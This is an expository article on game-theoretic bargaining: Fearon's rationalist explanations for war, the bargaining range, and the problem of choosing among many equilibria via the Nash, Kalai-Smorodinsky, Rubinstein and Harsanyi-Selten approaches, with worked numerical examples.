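# Why agents fight when a deal would suit them both: equilibrium selection in bargaining and Fearon's explanations for war

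## Why a costly fight is a puzzle, and why many possible agreements are a problem

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how parties with partly opposed interests divide something of value. Political scientists use it to study war, and some researchers in artificial intelligence now use it to study software agents that negotiate on people's behalf. The parties have some alternative to agreement, such as a war or a cancelled deal, but both lose something by taking it, so there is usually an agreement that both would prefer. The theory is mostly about why they sometimes fail to reach one.

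Scholars of war, following the political scientist James Fearon, look for the obstacles that keep rational leaders from reaching a settlement. Game theorists since John Nash have studied a different problem. A dispute usually has many workable settlements, which the parties rank differently, and assuming that the parties are rational is not enough to predict which one they will reach.

### Why rational states should be able to settle

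Wars are costly, yet they recur. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, set out to explain this for the hardest case, a dispute between two states whose leaders correctly weigh the risks and costs of fighting and act for the state as a whole. He put aside wars that leaders start out of bias or folly. He also put aside wars that leaders start because soldiers and citizens will bear the costs, although he thought these very important in practice.

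A common answer was that such leaders fight when each expects to gain more from war than they will lose. Fearon objected that this shows only why a leader might prefer war to the present state of affairs. An explanation also has to show that no negotiated settlement was available that both sides would have preferred to fighting. He made the same objection to the argument from anarchy, the absence of a world government that could punish the use of force. Anarchy means that nothing stops states from fighting, but it does not by itself explain why they would fight when they could settle the dispute with less harm to themselves.

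War is a puzzle because, whatever outcome it produces, both sides would have done better to adopt that outcome at the start and save the lives and money lost in fighting. This holds even if the costs are small, and even if one side thinks the war well worth fighting. Nobody knows the outcome in advance, so the states cannot write it into a treaty, but the next step in the argument shows that they do not need to know it.

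### The bargaining range

Suppose that states A and B dispute something worth 1 to each of them, for instance a stretch of territory. Let x be the share that goes to A, so that B receives 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A the amount cA and costs B the amount cB, win or lose, in the same units as the stake. Their expected payoffs from war are then:

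- for A: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA
- for B: (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 − cB = 1 − p − cB

This pair of payoffs is the *disagreement outcome*, what each party gets if they make no deal. A prefers a peaceful share x to war whenever x is greater than p − cA. B prefers the deal whenever 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, or equivalently, whenever x is less than p + cB. Both therefore prefer a deal to war for every x between p − cA and p + cB, an interval Fearon calls the *bargaining range*. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war, so the range exists whenever fighting is costly for at least one party.

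If p = 0.6, cA = 0.10 and cB = 0.15, war is worth 0.50 to A and 0.25 to B, and the bargaining range runs from 0.50 to 0.75. If A gets 0.60 of the territory and B gets 0.40, A is better off than in war by 0.10 and B by 0.15. Economists call this a *Pareto improvement*, a change in which at least one party gains and none loses. Military strength shifts the range without closing it. If A's probability of winning were 0.8, the range would run from 0.70 to 0.95. A stronger A can hold out for more, but it still has no reason to prefer war.

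Fearon gives the same argument with money. Two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. The fight is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), so any whole-dollar split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than fighting.

The costs in these formulas, cA and cB, are relative to the stake. If two states have little to gain from defeating each other, cA and cB are large even if the states expect light damage, so the range of acceptable deals is wide.

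The result needs three assumptions, and Fearon considered none of them especially strong:

- *There is one true probability that A would win.* The states may estimate it differently, and if both are optimistic this can hide the range from them. Rational states would still know that a range exists.
- *Neither state likes to gamble for its own sake.* Each must like an even split at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. A state that strictly prefers the safe option is risk-averse, and risk aversion makes the range wider. If both states are risk-averse, a range exists even when war is free. The assumption fails for a leader who resembles a compulsive gambler; Fearon names Hitler as a possible case.
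- *The parties can divide the stake finely enough.* Where they cannot split the thing itself, a payment or a concession on some other issue can do the same work.

The derivation gives a range of possible shares for A but doesn't pick one. Both sides want a deal somewhere in that range, but they disagree about where, because anything A gains comes from B. If A's share is 0.75, A gets the whole saving from peace, and if it is 0.50, B does.

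### Why every division in the range is an equilibrium

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, follows Nash and the economist Thomas Schelling in defining a *bargaining problem* as a situation with several self-enforcing agreements that all parties prefer to no agreement but rank differently. He argues that nearly every attempt at cooperation between states begins with a bargaining problem. An arms or trade treaty can take many forms, and governments have to agree on its terms before they can enforce it.

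The standard way to study the problem goes back to Nash. The abstract of his *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) describes two ways to build a theory of agreements. One is to state general properties that a solution should have, and the other is to model the negotiation itself as a game in which each party chooses its own moves. The best-known game of the second kind is the *Nash demand game*. Nash introduced it in 1953, according to Vincent Crawford's lecture slides on bargaining, *Behavioural Economics* (2013). Each side names the share it demands without seeing the other's demand. If the two demands are compatible, meaning here that they add up to no more than 1, each side receives what it demanded. Otherwise, both get the disagreement outcome.

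Let A and B play this game over their territory, with war as the disagreement outcome. Suppose A demands 0.60 and B demands 0.40. Could either do better by changing its own demand?

- If A asks for less, it receives less, and B's share stays the same.
- If A asks for more, the demands no longer fit. War follows and A expects 0.50 instead of 0.60.
- B faces the same choice. Asking for less loses it some territory, and asking for more brings a war worth 0.25 instead of 0.40.

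Neither party gains by changing its strategy alone. A set of strategies with this property, one for each party, is a *Nash equilibrium*. The same argument works whenever A demands x and B demands 1 − x, for any x between 0.50 and 0.75, so every division in the bargaining range is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many.

War can also be an equilibrium. If A demands 0.90 and B demands 0.80, the result is war, and neither side can do better by changing its demand alone. To make the demands compatible, A would have to cut its demand to 0.20 or B would have to cut its demand to 0.10, and each would be worse off with that share than fighting.

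An equilibrium needs no court to enforce it, because each party wants to do its part. But Clifton (2020) points out in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* that this is true only if each party believes that the others are playing the same equilibrium. A's demand of 0.60 is sensible if the other party demands 0.40, but it leads to war if the other party demands 0.45. The *equilibrium selection problem* is the question of which equilibrium will be played when a game has several and rationality alone does not single one out. Theorists have proposed formal rules that pick out one division, but the demand game itself contains no such rule.

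Even if A and B know p, both costs and each other's preferences exactly, each may still not know what the other will demand. Each side's best demand depends on what it expects the other to demand, which depends in turn on what the other expects. Crawford therefore treats coordination as a central problem in bargaining, and the parties' beliefs about each other as the main influence on the result. He quotes Schelling, who wrote that these "infinitely reflexive expectations must somehow converge on a single point".

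### A constructed example: insist or concede

A smaller, invented game makes the consequences easier to calculate. A and B have the same war payoffs as before, 0.50 and 0.25, but only two deals are possible. One gives A 0.70 and B 0.30, and the other gives A 0.55 and B 0.45. Both lie in the bargaining range. At the same time, each side chooses either to insist on the deal it prefers or to concede. If only one side insists, it gets its deal. If both insist, they go to war. If both concede, a fair coin decides between the two deals, which gives A 0.625 and B 0.375 on average.

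| | B insists | B concedes |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | 0.50, 0.25 (war) | 0.70, 0.30 |
| **A concedes** | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.625, 0.375 |

*A's payoff comes first in each cell.*

The game has two *pure* equilibria, meaning equilibria in which neither side leaves its choice to chance. In one, A insists and B concedes. A gets its best possible result, and B would drop from 0.30 to 0.25 by insisting too. In the other, B insists and A concedes. B gets its best possible result, and A would drop from 0.55 to 0.50 by insisting too. Neither equilibrium involves any fighting.

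There is also a *mixed* equilibrium, in which each side insists with some probability. A party will only randomize if both of its options are worth the same to it. Let q be the probability that B insists. Then A can expect:

- from insisting: 0.50q + 0.70(1 − q) = 0.70 − 0.20q
- from conceding: 0.55q + 0.625(1 − q) = 0.625 − 0.075q

The two are equal when 0.125q = 0.075, that is, when q = 0.6. If r is the probability that A insists, B gets 0.45 − 0.20r from insisting and 0.375 − 0.075r from conceding, which are equal at r = 0.6. So each side insists with probability 0.6, and war, which occurs when both insist, has probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A's expected payoff is 0.70 − 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.58, and B's is 0.45 − 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.33. The payoffs add up to 0.91. The missing 0.09 is the total cost of war, 0.25, multiplied by the probability that it happens.

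In this equilibrium, neither side would give up the gamble to accept the other's preferred deal. A expects 0.58 from the gamble and would get 0.55 for certain from B's preferred deal, while B expects 0.33 and would get 0.30 from A's. Both would do better if they could agree to concede and toss the coin, which would give A an expected 0.625 and B 0.375. But mutual concession is not an equilibrium of this game, because if A were sure that B would concede, it would insist and take 0.70.

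The demand game itself has equilibria of the same kind. Connell and Rasmusen, in *Splitting a Pie*, study two players who bid for shares of a pie. The players split the pie in proportion to their bids, but get nothing if the bids add up to more than the whole. In their Hawk-Dove equilibrium, each player bids either a low share a or the high share 1 − a. The same calculation as above gives a probability of 2a for the low bid and (1 − 2a)² for breakdown. The further apart the two bids are, the more of the pie the players waste on average. With bids of 30% and 70%, negotiations break down 16% of the time and each player expects 42% of the pie. With bids of 10% and 90%, they break down 64% of the time and each player expects 18%.

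### Two ways for the deal to fail

War can come about in two ways in the insist-or-concede game, and they are easy to confuse because each ends with both sides insisting.

In the mixed equilibrium, A and B each know that the other insists 60% of the time, and each chooses as well as it can given that knowledge. They still risk war, and telling them more about each other's strategy would not remove that risk, because their beliefs are already correct.

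The other failure is *mismatch*, in which the parties play strategies from different equilibria, so their demands are incompatible. Suppose that A and B each think the other equally likely to insist or concede. A expects 0.60 from insisting and 0.5875 from conceding, so it insists. B expects 0.35 from insisting and 0.3375 from conceding, so it insists too. Each has played its part in the equilibrium that favours it, and war is now certain, although each put the chance at one half. Here, more accurate beliefs could have prevented the fight. If A had known that B would insist, it would have conceded and received 0.55.

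DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, call mismatch "miscoordination" and consider bargaining problems particularly prone to it. In one of their examples, two people delegate the choice of a meeting time to AI assistants. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses these values, and a third slot is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each person believes that the other has probably sent an assistant that will give way to a firm demand. So each sends an assistant that always demands the slot that person prefers, and no meeting takes place. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each assistant read the other's code before choosing, but that does not help here because each assistant makes its demand whatever it reads.

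Both people in this example act rationally on mistaken beliefs. How much weight mismatch deserves therefore depends on how often capable parties would hold such beliefs, and we can't tell that from the example. Any game with two choices per side is also limited as a model of war. Fearon regards Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, as only a minimal model of bargaining, and the insist-or-concede game has the same structure. In real negotiations, the parties exchange offers and counteroffers over time, usually with some doubt about the least the other side would accept. Two governments that discover they have both insisted can often talk again before anyone fires.

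Still, the example contains none of the obstacles that Fearon named in 1995, namely hidden information, promises that cannot be enforced and, less convincingly in his view, indivisible stakes. A and B know each other's payoffs, and any deal they reach holds. Only two deals are available, but both lie inside the range, and the same mismatch can arise when the parties can divide the territory however they like. The number of possible agreements is therefore a separate candidate explanation for fighting. The explanations differ over which obstacle keeps the parties from reaching a deal when one exists in the range.

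## Can theory pick out one agreement?

Every division in the bargaining range is an equilibrium of the demand game, but some theorists have argued that rational parties should expect one particular division. If A and B are equally rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences, each can work through the other's reasoning as well as its own. If there is also one correct way to reason about the dispute, both will find it, both will know that the other has found it, and each will demand only the share that this reasoning gives it. Their demands could then fail to match only through a mistake.

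Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, made these idealising assumptions and asked how much satisfaction each party should expect from the chance to bargain. He held that this chance should have a definite value for each of them. Harsanyi (1966), in *A General Theory of Rational Behavior in Game Situations*, outlined a theory that derives a determinate solution for every class of game from postulates about rationality. If such a theory succeeds, sufficiently rational parties have no equilibrium selection problem.

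### Nash's axioms

Nash listed properties that a reasonable solution should have and proved that only one rule has them all. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, give the list as four requirements:

- *Efficiency.* No other available agreement is better for both parties.
- *Symmetry.* If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get equal payoffs. For Nash, this expressed equal bargaining skill.
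- *Scale invariance.* The numbers that measure a party's preferences have an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, like degrees of temperature. Changing the scale for one party should not change the agreement.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If the parties would choose some agreement from a large set, they should still choose it when some of the other agreements become unavailable.

The rule that meets all four is the *Nash bargaining solution*. It picks the agreement with the largest product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement outcome. In the territorial dispute, A gains x − 0.50 and B gains 0.75 − x, and the product is largest at x = 0.625. A gets 0.625 of the territory and B gets 0.375, so each gains half of the 0.25 they save by not fighting.

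The proof starts by rescaling both parties' payoffs so that each gains exactly 1 from the agreement with the largest product of gains. No available pair of gains can then add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery between that pair and (1, 1) could give the parties expected gains with a product above 1, the maximum. So we can enlarge the set of agreements to a symmetric one in which no pair of gains adds up to more than 2. In the enlarged set, (1, 1) is the only agreement that satisfies both efficiency and symmetry. By independence, (1, 1) must also be the solution of the original set, which is smaller but still contains it.

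Nash illustrated the rule with two people, Bill and Jack, who barter their belongings. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, but the scales have no common unit, so we can't conclude that Bill got the better deal. Nash's rule multiplies the gains for the same reason. Doubling all of Bill's numbers would double every product, so the same agreement would still have the highest product, but it could change which agreement has the highest sum.

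### Slight doubt about which demands fit

The axioms specify what a solution should look like, but not why parties in a demand game would arrive at it. Nash offered an argument for that in 1953. In his game, the parties first choose the threats they will carry out if talks fail, which fixes the disagreement outcome, and then name their demands. To choose among the many equilibria of the demand stage, he "smoothed" the game so that demands slightly above what is available still have some chance of being compatible, then let the smoothing shrink to zero.

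The territorial dispute shows how this works. Let s be the total of the two demands, and let h(s) be the probability that they are compatible. This probability is 1 as long as s is no more than 1, and falls smoothly towards 0 above that. Let a and b be the amounts by which A's and B's demands exceed their war payoffs. A's expected gain over war is a × h(s). If A raises its demand slightly, it gains in proportion to h(s) and loses in proportion to a times the rate at which h is falling. At A's best demand these balance:

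a = h(s) ÷ (rate of fall of h at s)

B faces the same calculation with b in place of a. The right-hand side is the same for both, so a = b.

For instance, let h(s) be exp(−(s − 1)²/ε) when s is above 1, where a larger ε means more doubt. With ε = 0.01, A demands 0.643 and B demands 0.393, and the demands fit with probability 0.88. With ε = 0.0001, they demand 0.625 and 0.375, the shares that the product rule gives, and almost always reach a deal. Rasmusen explains the even split in a related model: whoever has the larger share loses more from a breakdown, and so has less reason to be tough.

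*Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) points out that Nash did not specify a smoothing function. The game theorist Eric van Damme later supplied the exact theorem. Some ways of smoothing the game also leave other equilibria, but only the Nash solution remains under every method in the class van Damme considered.

Mathematicians have confirmed the result, but its relevance is in doubt. In their game theory textbook, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa called Nash's argument ingenious and sound but wrote that "we fail to see why it is relevant". Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, quote this remark and add a more specific objection. Earlier proofs had assumed smoothing that treats the parties equally. Duman and Trockel repeated the analysis with smoothing that affects them unequally, as if one party were more pessimistic than the other about the chance that excessive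 demands fit. They could then make any efficient division that benefits both sides the only stable one by adjusting how unequal the smoothing was.

In the territorial dispute, a weight of 0.8 on A's side selects 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B, the deal A favoured in the insist-or-concede game. A weight of 0.2 selects 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, the deal B favoured. Smoothing therefore narrows the possible agreements to one, but the even split of the gains comes from assuming that both parties see the risk in the same way. That assumption is reasonable for parties alike in every respect, but less so for two governments with different advisers and different experience of brinkmanship.

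Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, defend Nash's selection in another way. They formalise a suggestion Nash made but did not pursue, and extend the reasoning to repeated games in which the parties can sign contracts.

### A rival set of axioms

Critics of Nash's axioms have mostly objected to independence. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) uses four axioms to derive a different unique solution. Three of them, efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, are also Nash's. Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* explains that Nash's solution is the only one that satisfies these three and independence, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's is the only one that satisfies these three and *monotonicity*. Monotonicity says roughly that B should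 not end up worse off if new agreements raise the most B can get at every level of A's payoff without changing the most A could hope for.

Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose the best available agreements lie on straight lines from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.75) and from there to (1, 0), with A's payoff first and disagreement worth zero to both. Nash's rule picks (0.75, 0.75), where the product of the payoffs is largest. Then new agreements become possible, and the best ones lie on a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.70). At every level of A's payoff above zero, B can now get more than before. But the largest product is now at (1, 0.70), so B's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.70, and a government in B's position could fairly object.

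The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* gives both parties the same fraction of their own maximum gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. A party's maximum gain is the most it could gain from any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. In the example, both parties get 0.75 before the change and about 0.77 after it. This rule violates independence, because an agreement that nobody expects to adopt can affect the outcome by determining one party's maximum gain.

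### When reasonable rules disagree

The two solutions coincide in the territorial dispute but differ when the parties value the stake in different ways. Suppose A and B divide one unit of money and get nothing if they disagree. B values each extra bit of money equally, so its payoff uB is its share. A values extra money less the more it already has, and its payoff uA is the square root of its share. The best available payoffs then satisfy uB = 1 − uA².

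- *Nash.* The product uA(1 − uA²) is largest when 3uA² = 1, which gives uA = 0.577.
- *Kalai-Smorodinsky.* The most each could get is 1, so the two payoffs must be equal. Solving uA = 1 − uA² gives 0.618.
- *Highest total.* The sum uA + 1 − uA² is largest at uA = 0.50.

| Rule | A's payoff | B's payoff | A's share of the money | B's share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.577 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
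| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.618 |
| Highest total | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.750 |

If A follows Kalai and Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, A demands a payoff of 0.618 and B demands 0.667. They would need 1.049 units of money to meet both demands, about 5% more than they have, so they reach no deal and both get zero.

Each party followed a rule with a respectable argument behind it, and neither was greedy or careless. B even passed over the highest-total rule, which would have given it 0.75. That rule has its own weakness, because its result depends on the arbitrary scale of the payoffs. If we double all of A's numbers, it gives A the whole sum. But people do care about total benefit, so we can't rule out that someone would use it.

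### Taking turns to make offers

Axioms leave out the negotiation itself. Ariel Rubinstein modelled it in 1982, and his result is the best-known argument that the process can determine the outcome. Two players divide a sum worth 1. One proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses. A player who refuses makes the next proposal, and there is no limit on the number of rounds. Both players lose from delay, because they value a share received one round later at only d times the same share today, where d is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1.

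Rubinstein looked for equilibria that are *subgame perfect*, meaning that the strategies remain an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out when the time came. Suppose that whoever proposes asks for x. The other player can take 1 − x now, or refuse and ask for x in the next round, which is worth dx today. The proposer offers just enough to make acceptance worthwhile:

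1 − x = dx, so x = 1/(1 + d)

With d = 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.526 and the other player gets 0.474. They agree at once because both can foresee what would happen if the offer were refused.

To show that no other subgame-perfect equilibrium exists, let M be the most and m the least that a proposer can get in any such equilibrium. Someone who refuses becomes the next proposer and can count on at least m, worth dm today, so M is at most 1 − dm. Refusing is worth at most dM today, so m is at least 1 − dM. Together, these bounds imply that M − m is at most d(M − m). Since d is less than 1, M and m must be equal.

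The proposer's advantage shrinks as delay reduces the payoffs less. If d = 0.99, the first proposer gets 0.503. The model also supports Nash's rule over its rivals. If A and B bargain this way over the payoffs uB = 1 − uA² from the last example, and A proposes first, the same reasoning gives uA² = 1/(1 + d + d²). A's payoff is 0.607 at d = 0.9 and 0.580 at d = 0.99, and it tends to the Nash solution, 0.577, as d approaches 1.

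This single answer follows from assuming that the players strictly alternate offers, know each other's preferences and discount factors, and make no empty threats, and that nothing else happens between offers. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) relaxes the last assumption by letting the players' payoffs during disagreement depend on another game between them, as when states fight while they negotiate. The model can then have many subgame-perfect equilibria.

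### What a smallest unit of money changes

Rubinstein also assumed that the players can divide the sum as finely as they like. Van Damme, Selten and Winter (1989), in *Alternating bid bargaining with a smallest money unit*, found that uniqueness depends on this assumption.

Suppose one player always asks for some amount y, the other always asks for the rest, and each refuses anything less. In Rubinstein's model, this is never a subgame-perfect equilibrium. One player could raise its demand by less than the other would lose by waiting a round, and the other would do better to accept. But if money comes in cents, the smallest possible increase is one cent. When a round of delay costs less than that, the other player will refuse the increase, and the original division holds.

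Van Damme and colleagues consider bargaining over $50,000 with an annual interest rate of 10% and one minute per round. A minute's interest on the whole sum is about 0.95 cents. A player therefore loses more by giving up one more cent than by waiting a round, so every division of the $50,000 is an equilibrium. The same holds for sums up to $876 with one-hour rounds and up to $36.50 with one-day rounds.

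Delay is also possible. Van Damme and colleagues show that when rounds are short enough, almost any agreement in almost any round can be an equilibrium outcome. Both players wait because if either deviates from the expected path, play switches to an equilibrium in which that player gets nothing. They lose value by waiting even though they know each other's preferences exactly.

The paper questions whether real negotiators respond to a fraction of a cent, whether it comes from interest or from the smallest coin. It criticises Rubinstein's model for including interest but leaving out the smallest coin, which has an opposing effect. Their relative size determines which matters more. If the smallest unit is 1% of the sum and d = 0.9, a proposer's best and worst equilibrium shares differ by less than 0.10, so the theory still narrows the outcome considerably. If d = 0.995, the theory allows every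 division.

If there is a smallest unit and rounds are short, fixing the number of rounds gives nearly everything to the player who makes the last proposal. Without a smallest unit, a distant deadline makes hardly any difference.

### A general theory of selection

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), Harsanyi and Selten proposed criteria that pick one equilibrium in any game where the players cannot make binding agreements. They applied the theory to bargaining by treating the negotiation itself as such a game.

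*General Social Agents* (2025) uses a slightly modified version of Harsanyi and Selten's procedure as a benchmark. The benchmark first finds all the Nash equilibria, then filters them for efficiency, symmetry and *risk dominance*. If more than one remains, a calculation called the *tracing procedure* breaks the tie. The benchmark gave a single answer in 1,487 games. In 328 of them it chose an equilibrium that was better for every player than the alternatives, and in 1,026 it chose a risk-dominant one.

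Risk dominance measures how safe an equilibrium is when the players are unsure what the others will do. In a game with two players, two choices each and two pure equilibria, we calculate for each equilibrium what each player would lose by departing from it alone, then multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominates the other. *Playing it Safe* (2023) reports that Hans Carlsson and van Damme gave this criterion some support in 1993 by showing that a vanishingly small amount of noise leads players in such games to the risk-dominant equilibrium.

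In the insist-or-concede game's equilibrium where A insists and B concedes, A would lose 0.075 by deviating and B would lose 0.05. In the equilibrium where B insists, these losses are reversed. The products of the losses are equal, so risk dominance cannot select between the two equilibria. *The Ultimate Solution to the Quantum Battle of the Sexes game* (2009) explains that, for two-by-two games, Harsanyi and Selten's method selects either one of the pure equilibria or the mixed one. Here it has to select the mixed one, because the parties' positions are symmetrical once we measure payoffs from the war outcome, and neither pure equilibrium treats them alike. The theory therefore selects a single equilibrium, in which A and B go to war 36% of the time.

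If war were worth only 0.15 to B, the product for the equilibrium in which A insists would rise to 0.01125, while the other product would stay at 0.00375. The theory would then select the equilibrium in which A insists and B concedes, so there would be no war. The theory therefore removes mismatch in both cases but removes the risk of war only when something distinguishes the parties.

The tracing procedure begins with a *prior*, a starting belief about how each player will act. It then follows the equilibria of a series of adjusted games, in which the players' real strategies gradually replace the prior, until it reaches an equilibrium of the original game. Theorists are still developing alternatives, and *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (2026) studies a related method that starts with every player choosing each action with equal probability.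 A player who wants to use such a method must therefore also know which version the others are using.

### Both parties must expect the same rule

The same difficulty affects every rule discussed so far. Return to the money that A and B value differently, and suppose each commits in advance to demanding what either Nash's rule or Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives it:

| | B uses Nash | B uses Kalai-Smorodinsky |
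|---|---|---|
| **A uses Nash** | 0.577, 0.667 | 0.577, 0.618 |
| **A uses Kalai-Smorodinsky** | 0, 0 (no deal) | 0.618, 0.618 |

*A's payoff comes first in each cell.*

If both parties use Nash's rule, or both use Kalai and Smorodinsky's, neither gains by switching alone. A prefers that they both use Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and B prefers that they both use Nash's, so choosing a rule is itself a bargaining problem with the same structure as the insist-or-concede game. A better argument for one rule will help only if it persuades both parties and each knows the other is persuaded.

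Nash's 1950 argument skips this step. Nash reasoned that the parties' rational expectations must correspond to some available agreement and that, being rational, they would agree to it. This follows if rationality gives them a single pair of expectations, but that is the point in dispute. Nakayama (1988) makes the missing premise explicit in *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected-Utility Maximization*. He derives Nash's solution for two parties who each maximise their expected payoff, but needs three further axioms about how they form beliefs about each other.

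Two negotiators who learned the same theory, and know this about each other, may well satisfy such axioms. Others may converge through a focal point or a shared idea of fairness. In either case, they settle on one agreement partly because of their common background, whereas Nash and Harsanyi hoped rationality alone would be enough.

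## Fearon's 1995 explanation: hidden information, promises that cannot bind, indivisible stakes

Fearon's 1995 article is about why rational parties might reach no agreement at all, whereas Nash and Harsanyi wanted to know which agreement they would choose. In the article's main model, State A changes the status quo by itself, for instance by seizing land. State B can then accept the new division or go to war to reverse it. If A knows how B values war, it takes as much as B will accept without fighting. In the territorial dispute, where p = 0.6, cA = 0.10 and cB = 0.15, A takes 0.75, B keeps 0.25, and nobody fights. Because A alone sets the division, the states have no equilibrium selection problem, and any war in the model must have another cause.

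Fearon's argument starts from the three assumptions behind the bargaining range: there is one true probability of victory, neither state likes to gamble, and the states can divide the stake finely. An explanation for war has to show either that one of these assumptions fails or that something keeps the states from reaching a deal within the range.

### Five familiar explanations

Fearon applies this test to five arguments from the literature on war. Two of them, the appeal to anarchy and the claim that each side expects to gain more from war than it will lose, fail for the reasons given earlier. In the *security dilemma*, a variant of the anarchy argument, a state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbour less secure, and the neighbour may respond by attacking. But if the first state foresaw this response, it had good reason to offer a deal instead. If it didn't, it miscalculated, and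 we need to know why the two governments could not have cleared up the mistake by talking.

The usual account of *preventive war* has the same gap. It holds that a declining state attacks a rising one now because it expects the rising state to attack later. Yet the rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so it could offer concessions now and in the future. A later war would also be costly, so it is unclear why the declining state should expect one.

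The remaining two arguments do address the failure to settle, and in both the cause is miscalculation. The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while B puts its own at 0.7. A will accept no less than 0.70 of the territory. B thinks A's chance of winning is only 0.3, so it will concede at most 0.45. No division satisfies both. This happens whenever the two estimates sum to more than 1 + cA + cB.

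Rational leaders should rarely disagree this much. National pride may distort their estimates, and war is so complex that their analysts may reach different conclusions, but Fearon counts neither as a fully rational cause. He follows Harsanyi's view that rational people with the same information assign the same probabilities. Rational leaders can then disagree only if each has *private information*, such as military secrets or knowledge of what an ally will do. Each would know that their estimate leaves out the other's secrets. If they pooled what they knew, they would agree on the odds and could see the deals that both prefer to war.

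The last argument is that a state issues a challenge because it wrongly believes that its opponent won't fight. Scholars have said this of Germany in 1914, Japan in 1941 and North Korea before it invaded the South. Fearon asks why the challenger could not have asked its opponent whether it would fight. If we blame war on miscalculation, we also have to explain what keeps leaders from revealing what they know.

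### A demand that risks war

Fearon's answer starts from the choice a state faces when it cannot observe its opponent's costs. Suppose A makes one final demand. Both states know that p = 0.6 and cA = 0.10, but only B knows whether its own cost of war is 0.05 or 0.25. A thinks the two are equally likely.

B accepts any demand up to 0.6 plus its cost, so it accepts up to 0.65 if its cost is low and up to 0.85 if its cost is high. Only these two demands are worth considering for A. A demand below 0.65 gives up territory without reducing the risk of war, one between 0.65 and 0.85 carries the same risk as 0.85 for a smaller gain, and one above 0.85 makes war certain. War is worth 0.50 to A.

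| A demands | If B's cost is 0.05 | If B's cost is 0.25 | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.65** | B accepts: 0.65 | B accepts: 0.65 | 0.65 |
| **0.85** | War: 0.50 | B accepts: 0.85 | 0.675 |

A could get 0.65 for certain by asking for less, but the larger demand raises its average payoff by 0.025, so it accepts a 50% chance of war. The larger demand also lowers B's average payoff by 0.10. The net loss of 0.075 is the total cost of a war against the low-cost B (0.15) multiplied by the probability of that war.

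Let π be the probability that B's cost is high. The larger demand gives A an expected payoff of 0.85π + 0.50(1 − π), or 0.50 + 0.35π. This exceeds the 0.65 from the safe demand when π is above 0.15 ÷ 0.35, about 0.43. Below that threshold, A makes the safe demand and there is no war. The threshold depends on A's own cost of war, cA, and in general equals (0.05 + cA) ÷ (0.25 + cA). If cA were above 0.15, A would make the safe demand even if B's cost were equally likely to be high or low.

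This is the *risk-return trade-off*. A larger demand brings A more if B accepts, but B is less likely to accept it. Fearon shows that the result extends well beyond the case with two possible costs. Under broad conditions, A's best demand carries some risk of war as long as A's cost is small enough. The example also contradicts Blainey's suggestion that states which agree on relative power are very unlikely to fight. A and B agree that A would win 60% of the time, but A still makes a demand that leads to war half the time.

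### Why talk does not reveal the truth

If B could tell A its cost before A makes its demand, and A believed it, the war would not happen. But suppose A believed such claims and demanded only 0.65 from a B that claimed a low cost. A high-cost B would then make the same claim, because it would keep 0.35 instead of 0.15. Every B would claim a low cost, so A would learn nothing from the claim and go back to demanding 0.85.

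Fearon proves this for announcements that do not themselves reduce B's payoff. In any equilibrium in which A does not choose its demand at random, A demands the same amount whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. He conjectures, but does not prove, that A never randomizes in equilibrium, in which case the result would hold in every equilibrium. He allows an exception for states that deal with each other often enough in similar disputes to build a reputation for honesty.

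An announcement can inform A if it carries a burden or risk that would deter a state less willing to fight. Fearon lists five common methods: building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and taking a public stand that would embarrass the leader at home if the state backed down. Many of these actions work because they create a real risk of war, which a determined state fears less than a bluffing one does. A state may rationally run that risk to prove that it would fight, so these costly signals can make war either more or less likely.

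The sender also has to gain something from being believed. In the example, a low-cost B gets 0.35 whether it fights or persuades A to demand only 0.65, so it has no reason to give anything up to prove its toughness. A costly signal is worth sending only if B would get part of what the states save by avoiding war.

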